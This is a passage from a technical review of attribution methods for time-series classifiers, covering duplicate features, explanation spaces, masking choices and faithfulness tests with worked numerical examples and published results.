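All eleven numbers are correct for $f$. Changing one copy alone changes the score by only 0.05, and a deletion test that replaces one column at a time would also rank the RMS first. But any change to the recording that alters one copy alters all ten, so flattening the spikes until the kurtosis is average lowers the score by 0.5.

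An explanation limited to ten features must leave out one of the eleven. LIME would drop one of the copies, and which one would depend on sampling noise, because LIME varies the columns separately and their true coefficients are equal.

A different problem arises if the ten columns stay identical in every altered version of the input, as they do when someone alters the recording and recomputes the features. A lasso surrogate can then assign the full 0.5, which is the correct total, to one column and zero to the other nine. The choice of column is arbitrary, and a slightly different sample or column order can change it.

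Training can move the credit too, since one decision tree may split on the third copy and a retrained tree on the seventh.

### Grouping the features

Adding up the ten attributions fixes this for the weighted sum above, but not in general. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the kurtosis and the RMS are both high, and 0 otherwise. Both are high in the window and low in the background. The three classifiers below give the same output on every real window but use the ten copies differently.

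| How the classifier uses the copies | Sum over the ten copies | RMS |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must be high | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| It checks only one copy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one high copy is enough | 1/11 | 10/11 |

If all ten copies of the kurtosis must be high, the output requires eleven conditions, which share the credit equally. If one copy is enough, the RMS changes the output whenever at least one copy is added before it, which happens in 10/11 of the possible orders. So the copies' combined share of the credit can range from 1/11 to 10/11, depending on how the classifier handles duplicates that never differ in practice.

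Grouping the ten copies into one feature before the calculation, as with the yes/no columns of a category, gives 1/2 and 1/2 in all three cases. The explanation is then faithful to how $f$ uses the group. It no longer shows which copy the classifier used, but that hardly matters if the copies are identical.

Some readers or tests need a number for every member of a group. Papadeas and colleagues faced this when they computed Shapley values for segments of a series but had to score attributions to single time points. They divided the segment's value by its number of points:

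$$\phi_i=\frac{\phi_S}{|S|}$$

Giving every point the segment's full value would multiply the credit by the segment's length. Dividing the value among the points preserves the total but doesn't show how the points differ. This division improved the test scores in most cases, especially when the segments differed greatly in length.

Near-duplicate features are harder to group than exact copies. Ten autocorrelations at neighbouring delays clearly belong together, but the features from ROCKET's kernels are correlated to varying degrees, and the choice of cut-off for grouping them affects the explanation. Grouping the kernels by the part of the series they describe is also impossible, because each feature summarises the whole series.

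Another option is to prune features, as *Detach-ROCKET* (2023) does by selecting from ROCKET's large set in successive steps. A smaller set is easier to explain, but the explanation is then faithful to the pruned classifier, so it helps only if people deploy that classifier.

### Why the credit can't be converted back

One could try to explain a classifier that uses principal components by computing Shapley values for the components and translating them into values for the original columns. A blog post by the Netherlands eScience Center warns that the translated values would probably not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Translated values can also be wrong even if they have the right total.

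Suppose two sensors on a bearing measure vibration levels $a$ and $b$. Both are 1 in the window to be explained and 0 in the background. Principal component analysis replaces them, apart from scaling, with their sum $u=a+b$ and their difference $v=a-b$. The window then has $u=2$ and $v=0$, and the background has zero for both. Here are the Shapley values for two classifiers:

| Classifier | $u$ | $v$ | $a$ | $b$ |
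|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(u+v)/2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two classifiers have identical attributions to the components. But $(u+v)/2$ equals $a$, so the classifier in the bottom row ignores sensor $b$, while the other uses both sensors equally. Any formula that starts from the values 1 and 0 gives the same result for both classifiers, so it can't be correct for both.

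This happens because the two calculations query the classifier at different points. Varying $u$ and $v$ separately produces only the window itself and the background, where the classifiers agree. Varying $a$ and $b$ separately also produces an input with $a=1$ and $b=0$ (so $u=1$ and $v=1$), where the classifiers output 0.5 and 1.

If both the transformation and the classifier are linear, multiplying their coefficients gives the right values for the sensors, but this uses the classifier's coefficients, not the Shapley values of the components. In general, one has to compute a new explanation with the original columns as features and the transformation as part of the pipeline being explained.

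### Explaining the pipeline from the raw record

*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč et al., 2020) explains time series classifiers by attributing their predictions to slices of the input. It cuts the record into at most 30 slices and replaces some of them, either with artificial values such as an average or noise, or with the same slices of another record. The complete classifier then processes each altered record, recomputing features such as shapelet distances or word counts, and KernelSHAP fits an attribution for every slice. Duplicate features cause no problem because they are all recomputed from the same altered record. If a spike affects 500 features, removing it changes all 500 together.

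For some classifiers, one can also compute attributions for the features and map them back to the record. A shapelet has a best-matching stretch in the series, so one can add the shapelet's attribution to the time points in that stretch. The same works for words. This method is simple, but a shapelet has a best match even if nothing in the series resembles it. When the classifier responds to the *absence* of a pattern, the attribution goes to whichever stretch is least dissimilar to the shapelet.

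Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the two approaches on 61 data sets, with five series from each. For many intervals, they looked for real series that matched the original outside the interval but differed as much as possible inside it. They then correlated the drop in the classifier's output with the total attribution inside the interval. The published scores are relative to the best method for each classifier:

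| Classifier | Features | Ten variants of timeXplain | Feature credit mapped back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapelet transform | distances to shapelets | 0.89 to 1 | 0.94 |
| WEASEL | counts of frequency words | 0.94 to 1 | 0.97 |
| SAX-VSM | counts of words for shapes | 0.85 to 0.93 | 1 |

Mapping the credit back was clearly better for SAX-VSM, even though the test replaces stretches of time much as timeXplain does. For the other two classifiers, the choice of replacement values mattered more than the choice of approach. Because the best score in each row is always 1, the results rank the methods but don't show how faithful even the best one was.

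An explanation from the raw record is faithful to the effect of altering the record, but it doesn't identify the features behind that effect. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses only the frequency spectrum. Removing a slice with a spike weakens certain frequencies, so the slice appears important in the explanation, even though the classifier has no feature for a spike at that time. They offer alternatives that remove frequency bands from a slice, or change the mean or variance of the whole series, but users may need to know something about the classifier to choose among them.

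In the first version of their paper, Mujkanovic and colleagues explained several classifiers on 33 data sets and measured how closely the attributions to time slices correlated between classifiers. TSF summarises intervals of time and RISE uses only frequency features, yet their median correlation was 0.56, while most pairs of classifiers were below 0.40. A user who saw only the coloured slices could easily conclude, mistakenly, that TSF and RISE used the same features. Mujkanovic and colleagues end the paper by calling for a technique that detects such artifacts.

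### A test with known shapelets

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) tested *S-LIME*, a variant of LIME, on classifiers whose relevant shapelets they knew. To avoid LIME's trouble with narrow kernels, S-LIME fades each segment of a series partly towards zero instead of switching it off. If S-LIME allows only slight fading, its coefficients approach the rate at which the classifier's output changes as each segment fades.

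One classifier was a logistic regression that used at most ten of 100 random shapelets, and the other was Fast Shapelets, a decision tree. Each explanation method could report six segments. The score was coverage, the share of the truly relevant stretches of the series that overlap with a reported segment.

| Data set | Classifier | S-LIME | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.73 |
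| FordA | Fast Shapelets | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| StarlightCurves | Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| StarlightCurves | Fast Shapelets | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Coverage is more lenient than feature recall, because an explanation can overlap with every relevant stretch without showing which shapelet the classifier used there. The paper doesn't report precision for time series. The tree's lower scores are unsurprising, since its output changes only when a distance crosses a threshold, so slight fading usually doesn't change it.

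Gaudel and colleagues also found that coverage was highest at about the kernel width that gave the highest $R^2$. They recommend using $R^2$ to choose the width when the relevant features are unknown. In the handwriting experiment, $R^2$ was highest for the worst representation. The two findings are compatible because a score can help to choose a setting for one classifier and one representation and still be misleading when the representation changes.

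### Tests on ROCKET and its relatives

More recent tests have included ROCKET-like classifiers, but these tests score attributions to time points, segments or channels, not to the kernels' outputs, so they provide little direct evidence about the features. *ShapeX* (2025), for example, includes MultiRocket, a larger relative of MINIROCKET, among its four classifiers, but its main results concern a Transformer, a type of neural network. There seem to be no comparable tests for classifiers built on tsfresh or catch22.

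In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) compared nine attribution methods, two of which the paper introduces, with random attributions on MINIROCKET. They set the 10% of time points with the most positive attributions to zero, separately did the same for the 10% with the most negative, and scored each method by the difference between the two resulting probabilities. The nine methods' average scores over five data sets ranged from 0.091 to 0.213, compared with 0.027 for random attributions. On the Wine data set, however, random attributions scored 0.154 and beat five of the nine methods, including the one with the best overall average.

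The replacement value makes these scores hard to interpret. In the same paper, 42 of 49 ROCKET classifiers, each trained on a different two-class data set, assigned an all-zero series to one class with a probability above 0.95, so zero is evidently not neutral for them. For MINIROCKET, the reason is that each kernel's weights add up to zero, which makes the weighted sum zero in the interior of any flat stretch, whatever its level. The stretch therefore counts fully towards every feature with a negative threshold and not at all towards those with a positive one. Filling a gap with a constant changes thousands of features, even if the constant is the mean rather than zero.

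Le Nguyen and Ifrim also wrote a pipeline by hand, which is a better test of whether an explanation method can trace a prediction through computed features to the raw input. The pipeline counts the cycles in two short sine waves, estimates their frequencies and checks whether the sum exceeds 60. The correct attribution for each time point in a wave is that wave's frequency minus 30, and points outside the waves get zero. They compared these values with TSHAP's attributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional. With the training data as the background, the similarity was 0.906. With zeros as the background, it was −0.174, which means the attributions were on balance opposite to the correct ones. Two LIME variants for time series scored 0.267 and 0.623.

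Papadeas and colleagues found that the best background can also depend on the test. They explained MINIROCKET on GunPoint, a data set of hand movements, using either zeros or the average training series as the background. The average did better in a test that replaces time points with values typical of another class, while zeros did better in one that replaces them with noise or means. In the second test, the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as they corrupted the series, which violates the assumption that removing important points makes predictions worse.

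Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) explained Hydra, the classifier from the *HYDRA* paper, in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*. Hydra's kernels compete in groups, and its features count how often each kernel is the best match. The researchers generated one data set in which 20 of 40 channels were informative, and a single-channel data set in which 10,000 of 20,000 time points were informative. They averaged the attributions over many series and kept the features whose average was above an automatic cut-off.

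| Method | Background | Informative channels found | Informative time points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one feature at a time | average of the class averages | 19 | 9,000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | average of the class averages | 9 | 10,000 |
| Replacing one feature at a time | zeros | 4 | 6,000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | zeros | 2 | 3,000 |

None of the four combinations selected an uninformative channel or time point. The background again made a large difference, and neither method was consistently better. The known answer describes which parts of the data are informative, but Hydra may not have used every informative channel. Averaging and the cut-off also affect the counts, so a low count isn't proof that the individual explanations were unfaithful.

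### Attributing to features the classifier never read

If neither the generated features nor the time points mean much to the reader, one can choose new features just for the explanation. *TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) does this for neural networks that forecast monthly furniture sales and electricity demand. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes predictions to high-level patterns.

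TSFeatLIME splits a series into a moving average and the fluctuations around it, swaps blocks of the fluctuations and adds the average back. The network makes a forecast from each altered series alone. TSFeatLIME then computes readable features of each altered series, such as the value one month earlier or the mean of the last three months, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's forecasts from those features.

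Ma and colleagues found that giving more weight to altered series close to the original improved the local fit in every comparison. For the sales data, with past monthly values as features, the mean absolute error fell from 0.0241 to 0.0069. The choice of features made little difference to the fit for the sales data, but for electricity the error was 0.0039 with past monthly values and 0.0095 with means over longer and longer periods. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the choice makes no significant difference.

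Even a perfect fit wouldn't settle how much each feature matters. Suppose a network forecasts $0.6y_1+0.4y_2$, where $y_1$ is last month's value and $y_2$ the value from the month before. If the explanation uses $y_1$ and the two-month mean $m=(y_1+y_2)/2$ instead, the same forecast becomes

$$0.2\,y_1+0.8\,m$$

Last month's coefficient has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, although the network and its forecasts are unchanged. The original 0.6 is the effect of raising last month's value while the month before stays the same. The new 0.2 is the effect of raising it while the two-month mean stays the same, which requires lowering the month before by an equal amount.

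Such an explanation is faithful to how the forecasts vary with the chosen features across the altered series, but it isn't evidence that the network computes those features. In Rudin's example, race could likewise summarise the rearrest predictions without being an input. The explanation may still be useful. When Ma and colleagues asked 160 people to predict whether a forecast would rise or fall after a change to the series, the explanations helped people without a computer science background significantly more. But a reader who takes the 0.2 as the effect of last month's sales alone will underestimate that effect by a factor of three.

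## Explaining classifiers that read raw signals

When a classifier reads the raw signal, there is almost no feature-computing step, so explaining $f$ and explaining the pipeline are almost the same task. But an engineer learns nothing from an attribution to a single sample, such as sample 7,412 of a vibration window, and changing one sample in 16,000 rarely changes the output. Anyone who applies LIME to a signal therefore has to decide which larger pieces of the record to explain and what to put in place of a missing piece.

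### Cutting up the record

LEFTIST, which *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024) describes as the first explanation method for time series that works with any model, cuts the series into segments of equal length. Later variants fit the segments to the data. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (2023) uses both equal windows and segments chosen to keep their samples as close as possible to the segment mean. According to *TS-MULE* (2021), no general solution exists because signals are hard to segment sensibly without knowledge of the domain, whereas a patch of similar pixels in an image usually corresponds to an object that people recognise.

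A record of eight samples is enough to show what these choices do:

$$1,\;0,\;-1,\;0,\;1,\;0,\;-1,\;0$$

It contains one oscillation, which repeats every four samples. Suppose a classifier's output is the strength of that oscillation, whatever its timing:

$$f(x)=\tfrac14\left|\sum_{t=0}^{7}x_t\,e^{-i\pi t/2}\right|$$

The output for this record is 1. If we cut the record into four segments of two samples each, every segment contains one peak or trough. Setting any segment to zero lowers the output by 0.25, regardless of how many others are already zero. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore give every segment an attribution of 0.25, and LIME's surrogate fits perfectly.

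Plotted over time, this explanation is a uniform band of colour. It is correct, since no part of the record matters more than another, but it doesn't show the oscillation. A classifier that measured only loudness, by adding up the absolute values of the samples and dividing by four, would get the same attributions.

The recipe for changing the explanation space gives a more useful answer. If the features are frequencies, setting the record's one oscillation to zero takes the output to 0, and the other frequencies were zero already. One component gets an attribution of 1 and the rest get nothing. (The loudness classifier would get the same result for this record too. To tell the two apart, one needs a record with a second tone, which would change the loudness but not the strength of the first tone.)

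Segment length also affects the explanation. With single samples as features, the peaks and troughs get 0.25 each and the zeros between them get 0, so the explanation looks striped. With segments of four samples, each half of the record gets 0.5. On a real bearing window, 30 equal slices would last about 8 milliseconds each. If the balls struck the crack 100 times a second, most slices would contain one strike, and masking a slice would remove one strike out of 25. The prediction could depend entirely on the rhythm of the strikes, and every slice could still get a small attribution.

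### Filling the gap

The 2023 study of machine sensors replaces a segment with zeros, the segment's own mean, or random noise. Mujkanovic and colleagues can also use the same segment from another record. The table shows how some of these replacements change the eight-sample record cut into four segments.

| Replacement | Output with one segment replaced | Output with all four replaced | KernelSHAP value per segment |
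|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The segment's own mean | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Random +1 or −1 (averages) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| The same tone, half a cycle later | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing each segment with its own mean removes little here, because the segments are shorter than the oscillation. The four means are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which form a stepped version of the same tone. With segments of four samples, the means would be zero and the tone would disappear. Noise contains some of every frequency, but in a window of 16,000 samples any single frequency would have a strength of only about 0.014.

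The last row, where the replacement comes from another record with the same tone but different timing, is the most misleading. A mixture of the two records has a weaker tone than either. KernelSHAP gives every segment zero because the classifier's output is the same for both records, and a reader who sees only these zeros could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the signal. A very narrow LIME kernel would give each segment about 0.5.

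Masking also adds frequencies to a record, because zeroing a segment leaves a gap with sharp edges. In our record, zeroing any one segment raises the strength of an oscillation with three cycles per record from 0 to 0.25. If a second classifier measures that oscillation, its output rises by the same amount whichever segment is masked, so a narrow LIME kernel gives every segment a coefficient near −0.25. These coefficients make every segment look like evidence against the oscillation, but the mask created it. This could matter for a bearing classifier, since a fault also produces abrupt changes. Joining the two sides of the gap with a straight line avoids the jumps but leaves corners, and it still removes the original oscillation inside the gap.

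The size of the pieces also affects deletion tests. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022), which compares nine attribution methods on time series, warns that replacing connected stretches in a test favours methods that highlight connected stretches. No method was consistently best across the paper's six measures.

### LIME and KernelSHAP in several explanation spaces

Rezaei and Liu tried their recipe on eight data sets, with nine attribution methods and two kinds of network trained on raw signals. Their faithfulness score, introduced earlier, counts the predictions that change class when they zero every feature with a non-negligible attribution. These are some of the results for AudioMNIST (speech), FordA (engine noise) and ECG5000 (heartbeats):

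| Data set and space | KernelSHAP, ResNet | LIME, ResNet | KernelSHAP, InceptionTime | LIME, InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST, time | 87% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| AudioMNIST, frequency | 75% | 34% | 68% | 21% |
| AudioMNIST, time and frequency | 91% | 15% | 89% | 18% |
| FordA, time | 51% | 6% | 43% | 7% |
| FordA, frequency | 63% | 14% | 47% | 16% |
| FordA, time and frequency | 82% | 20% | 66% | 15% |
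| ECG5000, time | 3% | 1% | 75% | 9% |
| ECG5000, differences | 98% | 74% | 93% | 40% |

In the time domain, zeroing the points LIME listed never changed an audio classifier's prediction. Rezaei and Liu used LIME's default settings, which usually kept only a few features, so the test zeroed only a few points of each recording. Suppose LIME lists just one peak of the eight-sample record, and the classifier's threshold for "tone present" is 0.5. Zeroing that peak leaves the output at 0.75, so the explanation fails the test even though no other sample has a larger effect. A score of 0% therefore shows that LIME's list was far from complete, but not that the listed points were the wrong ones.

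High scores can overstate how faithful an explanation is. On FordA with ResNet, all the methods except LIME scored between 51% and 57% in the time domain, and seven of those eight were within one percentage point of each other. This is probably because their attributions covered nearly the whole record, so the test erased almost everything and the network put every blank record in the same class. About half of the predictions would then change, however good or bad the attributions were. KernelSHAP's 51% is therefore weak evidence that it explained this network better than LIME did.

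Part of the difference between spaces comes from what zero means in each. In many data sets, each record is rescaled to an average of zero, so a zero in a record of electricity use means average consumption, not an appliance that is switched off. Rezaei and Liu's "min-zero" space shifts the record so that its lowest value is zero, and stores the shift as an extra number so it can be undone. Another space uses the difference between each sample and the one before it, so zero means no change. This suits heartbeats, which are separated by nearly flat stretches. LIME's score for ResNet on ECG5000 rose from 1% to 74% with differences and to 75% with min-zero. But zeroing one difference shifts every later sample, so scores for different spaces aren't directly comparable.

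Rezaei and Liu recommend choosing a space partly by how few features the attributions concentrate on. For FordA with ResNet, six of the eight methods that passed their minimum faithfulness score were most concentrated in the frequency domain, as expected for engine noise. Concentrated explanations are easier to read, but LIME's were concentrated in every space, mostly because its settings forced them to be.

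### What forced sparsity does to a spread-out pattern

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, found a way to detect when explanations in time and frequency can't be describing the same pattern. They use the uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a signal can be in both. If a record of $N$ samples has $N_t$ that are not zero, and its Fourier transform has $N_f$ coefficients that are not zero, then

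$$N_t\,N_f\ge N$$

The eight-sample record has four non-zero samples. It has two non-zero coefficients because the transform lists each oscillation twice. The product of the two counts is $4\times2=8$. A single spike has one non-zero sample, but all eight of its coefficients are non-zero.

They compute attributions separately in time and in frequency, then check whether the pair satisfies this bound. Attributions are rarely exactly zero, so they use a version of the bound that ignores small values. If both sets of attributions are too concentrated to satisfy it, they must refer to different patterns. In one example from a network that forecast pedestrian counts, the time attributions highlighted the last time step and the frequency attributions highlighted a particular frequency. Another network distinguished adults from newborns by their pulse, heart and breathing signals. Its time attributions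 highlighted an irregularity in the waveform, but its frequency attributions highlighted the record's average level, which differed considerably between the two groups in the training data. An auditor who looked only at the time attributions could easily have missed that shortcut.

On FordA, LIME's pairs broke the bound in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the network, while those of most other methods never did. LIME's pairs also broke it in 64% to 100% of cases on synthetic records whose only distinguishing pattern was a wave, so a violation by LIME isn't evidence of a second pattern. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the number of features in LIME's surrogate. In our example, a surrogate limited to one feature would give a single peak in time and a single oscillation in frequency. The reader would see an event at one moment plus a tone, although the record contains only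 the tone.

To fix this, they run LIME many times with different random seeds and combine the results. For one synthetic record, combining 100 runs restored the whole sine wave in the time domain and removed some spurious frequencies. Combining runs works because the peaks are equally useful, so each run picks a different few.

Averaging recovers the shape of the explanation better than the size of its coefficients. If each run selects one of the four peaks and troughs and gives it a coefficient of 0.25, the average for each is about 0.06, and the four averages add up to 0.25 instead of 1. Averaging also helps only if sampling noise makes the runs differ. If one peak is slightly taller than the others and each run uses enough altered copies, every run will select that peak, and averaging 100 identical explanations changes nothing. Raising the limit on the number of features would be more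 direct, but Rezaei and colleagues write that the software library they used has no easy way to raise it to the size of the whole input.

### Classes that depend on a hidden quantity

Some properties of a signal, such as an oscillation, belong to the whole record and not to any time point. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, studied such properties systematically. They generated signals as sums of sine waves. The class depended on a short pattern in the signal in four experiments, and on the frequency, phase (timing) or amplitude of the waves in six others. They explained the classifiers with LIME, KernelSHAP and two gradient-based methods, and found that the results weren't interpretable when the class depended on one of these wave properties. They saw the same problem in real vibration records from bearings.

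The classifiers had mostly learned these quantities well. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that a convolutional network was 96% accurate for frequency and phase and nearly perfect for amplitude, so poor learning can't be why its explanations failed. Poor learning could explain the failure for one recurrent network, which was only 52% accurate for phase.

In a workshop paper from the same year, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance*, the group wrote that they knew of no post hoc method that could highlight influential hidden information. A reversible change of explanation space now largely solves this problem for frequency. It also partly solves it for amplitude, since an explanation can at least show which component's strength matters.

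Phase is harder to attribute. Suppose a classifier checks whether a wave starts at a peak or a trough. Removing the wave's frequency removes both its timing and its strength, so an attribution to that frequency doesn't reveal which one the classifier used. Attributing the prediction to strength and phase separately is also difficult, because phase has no neutral value. Setting it to zero makes the wave start at its peak, which is one of the two classes.

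When time attributions are unreadable, Schröder and colleagues recommend finding a similar record from the other class and overlaying the two to show any shift in timing or difference in height. They also suggest computing the relevant quantities first and training the classifier on those. The explanation then concerns engineered features and the dependence between them.

### Tall peaks and flat stretches in heart signals

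An attribution method may assign more importance to one part of a signal because it is taller, even when doctors know that another part matters. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) tested this on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained one network for each of four heart conditions and explained correct positive predictions with 13 gradient-based methods. They then combined the attributions over many heartbeats and measured how much fell within the region that doctors should examine according to medical guidelines.

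The relevant region differs sharply between conditions. In myocardial ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), it is the ST segment, a nearly flat stretch just after the tallest spike. In the two bundle branch blocks, which delay the electrical signal, it is the spike itself.

| Method | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 50.4% | 4.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
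| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4% | 63.8% | 87.0% | 75.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1% | 29.0% | 96.2% | 80.6% |
| Random attributions | 34.0% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

LRP-ε passes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the samples. The SIGN variant uses only each sample's sign, not its height. Tests on bundle branch blocks alone would have made LRP-ε look excellent. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random attributions for at least one condition. Integrated gradients had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the height of the signal.

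These figures measure plausibility, as Gumpfer and colleagues stress. A network might recognise ischemia from the waves around the ST segment, in which case an attribution that followed the guidelines would be unfaithful. They argue that one network can't account for both 4.6% and 63.8%. This holds if both numbers are meant to locate the evidence the network uses, but the two methods also measure somewhat different things, and only a test on the network could show which result is more useful.

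They didn't test LIME or KernelSHAP, but the same bias can arise with those methods because setting a tall peak to zero changes a record far more than setting a flat stretch to zero. Suppose a classifier's score is 5 times the level of the ST segment plus 0.5 times the height of the spike, and a patient has an ST level of 0.1 millivolts and a spike of 1.5 millivolts. Replacing the signal with zeros gives the ST segment an attribution of 0.5 and the spike 0.75. Replacing it with a healthy heartbeat that has an ST level of 0 and the same spike still gives the ST segment 0.5, but gives the spike 0. Both explanations are correct, but a cardiologist who asks what distinguishes this patient from a healthy one needs the second.

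Löffler and colleagues include a quick "sanity" test in their comparison to detect explanations that merely follow the signal. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and generates a new explanation. If the explanation barely changes even though the network can no longer classify anything, it mostly reflects the signal. They caution that the outcome also depends on the data, so this test shouldn't decide between methods by itself.

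### The same pattern in a different context

The meaning of a short pattern can also depend on the rest of the record. For example, a spike in heart rate during exercise means something different from a spike at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, argue that most explanation methods for time series score such patterns without accounting for their context.

This isn't quite true of LIME and KernelSHAP, which query the classifier on the whole record. Suppose a classifier outputs "faulty" if a spike occurs in a record with no upward trend. In a flat record, masking the spike changes the output, so the output is attributed to the spike. In a rising record with the same spike, the output is "healthy" whether or not the spike is masked, so the spike gets zero attribution. Both attributions are right, but the first omits the condition that the record has no upward trend. Masking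 short stretches of the flat background doesn't create a trend, so the engineer can't learn from the explanation that the lack of one mattered.

CoLaX trains a separate network to recognise short patterns and summarise the whole record, and uses the summary to decide which stretches to explain. It then computes Shapley values for those stretches by querying the original classifier, filling the gaps by linear interpolation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four synthetic data sets with planted patterns, scoring how well the attributions ranked the planted time points above the rest (1 is perfect). On MCC-E, where identical patterns occur in different contexts, CoLaX scored 0.933, ShapeX 0.641 and integrated gradients 0.363. Removing the summary lowered CoLaX's score to 0.290 on MCC-E, but only from 0.977 to 0.902 on another set, MCC-H. On real ECGs, CoLaX scored slightly higher than ShapeX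 (0.741 against 0.723), but ShapeX was better on the other two measures.

The comparison didn't include LIME, and the planted patterns describe the data, which the classifier may have used differently. CoLaX also leaves everything outside its chosen stretches unchanged, so a time point that its own network doesn't select gets a score of zero even if the classifier depends on it, and an auditor could miss it. CoLaX uses context to help choose the stretches, but its final explanation is still a set of scores along the time axis, without the condition under which a spike counts as a fault.

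### Packet bytes

Network traffic is a different kind of raw signal because its numbers are codes. In an internet packet, the protocol byte is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. Their average, 11.5, isn't a protocol, and 0 is a valid code rather than a blank. It therefore makes little sense to replace values with means, noise or interpolated values.

*Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification* (Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang, 2025) presents Traffic-Explainer, a method for explaining classifiers that read bytes. The classifier converts each byte into a list of numbers, and Traffic-Explainer multiplies that list by a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights so that the predicted class stays likely while few bytes keep a high weight. This avoids choosing a replacement byte, but no real input contains a half-weighted byte. The method also needs access to the classifier's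 first layer, whereas LIME needs only the classifier's outputs.

They compared the methods on four public data sets by keeping only the top-rated bytes, or removing only those, and checking the prediction. These are the results for the top 5%:

| Data set and method | Prediction kept with only these bytes | Prediction changed without them |
|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic, LIME | 94.9% | 69.4% |
| VPN traffic, Traffic-Explainer | 97.5% | 82.8% |
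| VPN traffic, random bytes | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Traffic without Tor, LIME | 69.0% | 21.0% |
| Traffic without Tor, Traffic-Explainer | 96.1% | 71.1% |
| Traffic without Tor, random bytes | 42.4% | 1.8% |

(The paper's appendix defines the last column as the share of predictions that *stay the same*. That can't be right, since removing random bytes would then change over 95% of predictions.)

LIME did much better than chance here, unlike on AudioMNIST. One reason may be that the scores belong to the 256 possible byte values and a padding symbol, not to positions in the packet. Removing a value can thus affect many places at once, just as LIME removes every occurrence of a word from a text. However, readers can't tell from the explanation whether a value mattered in the header or in the message, which a network operator would probably want to know. The "top 5%" also means about 13 values, which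 could make up far more than 5% of a packet.

SHAP's scores were identical whether the test used the top 1%, 5% or 10% of bytes, and removing those bytes never changed a prediction, although removing random bytes sometimes did. This looks more like a fault in how the experiment ran SHAP or selected its bytes than a fair result for the method, so it is weak evidence about Shapley values on packets.

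Ponraj and colleagues also swapped the top 10% of bytes between traffic from different countries. The predicted country often switched accordingly, even for classifiers that Traffic-Explainer hadn't explained. This is good evidence that the bytes carry information about the country. The test is also stronger than deletion in one respect, because the new bytes come from real traffic. But the paper's claim that the altered packets stay valid is doubtful. An internet checksum is a sum over a packet's own contents, so swapping values between two packets will generally invalidate it unless someone recomputes it.

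## Comparing faithfulness across representations

LIME scored well on packet bytes in experiments by Ponraj and colleagues and less well on flow statistics in experiments by El-Mahmoud and colleagues. These scores don't show that LIME explains raw bytes more faithfully than engineered statistics, because they come from different measures, classifiers and data. Using the same measure wouldn't make them comparable either, since a single deletion can remove far more of what the classifier uses in one representation than in another.

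### Exact explanations with different scores

In the eight-sample record discussed earlier, a classifier measures the strength of one oscillation. The exact attributions are 0.25 for each of four segments or, in the frequency domain, 1 for one of five components and 0 for the rest. Zeroing one segment (two of the eight samples) lowers the output by a quarter, while zeroing the top component lowers it to 0. If a deletion test removes every feature in turn, the area under the curve is 0.50 for the segments and 0.10 for the frequencies. Lower is better, so the frequency explanation looks five times as good, although both are exact.

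The result reverses for a different record. Suppose seven samples are zero, one is a spike of 1, and the classifier outputs the height of that spike. One segment then accounts for the whole output. In the frequency domain, the spike is spread over all five components, and none accounts for more than a quarter of the output.

| Record | Space | Area, exact attributions | Area, random order (average) |
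|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Oscillation | frequency | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Spike | time | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Spike | frequency | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Comparing each score with that of a random order doesn't solve the problem. For the oscillation in time, exact attributions score no better than a random order, because all four segments matter equally and every order gives the same curve.

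Matching the deletions by size doesn't solve the problem either. Zeroing one segment of the oscillation and halving the whole oscillation both change the record by 1 (the sum of squared changes), but the first lowers the output by 0.25 and the second by 0.5.

Only the explanation space differs in these examples. A comparison between engineered statistics, generated features and raw samples usually also changes the classifier, the number of features and what "removed" means. A tester might replace a statistic with its average, a stretch of signal with zeros, and a program instruction with one that does nothing. These replacements won't necessarily disturb a classifier equally. Even the same relative amount of noise can have very different effects. Rezaei and Liu added noise equal to 1% of the typical spread of values in each explanation space and measured how much a network's output changed.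 On recordings of kitchen appliances, the output changed about 31 times as much when they added the noise to the differences between samples as when they added it to the samples. One likely reason is that errors in the differences accumulate when the signal is rebuilt.

### One classifier in several spaces

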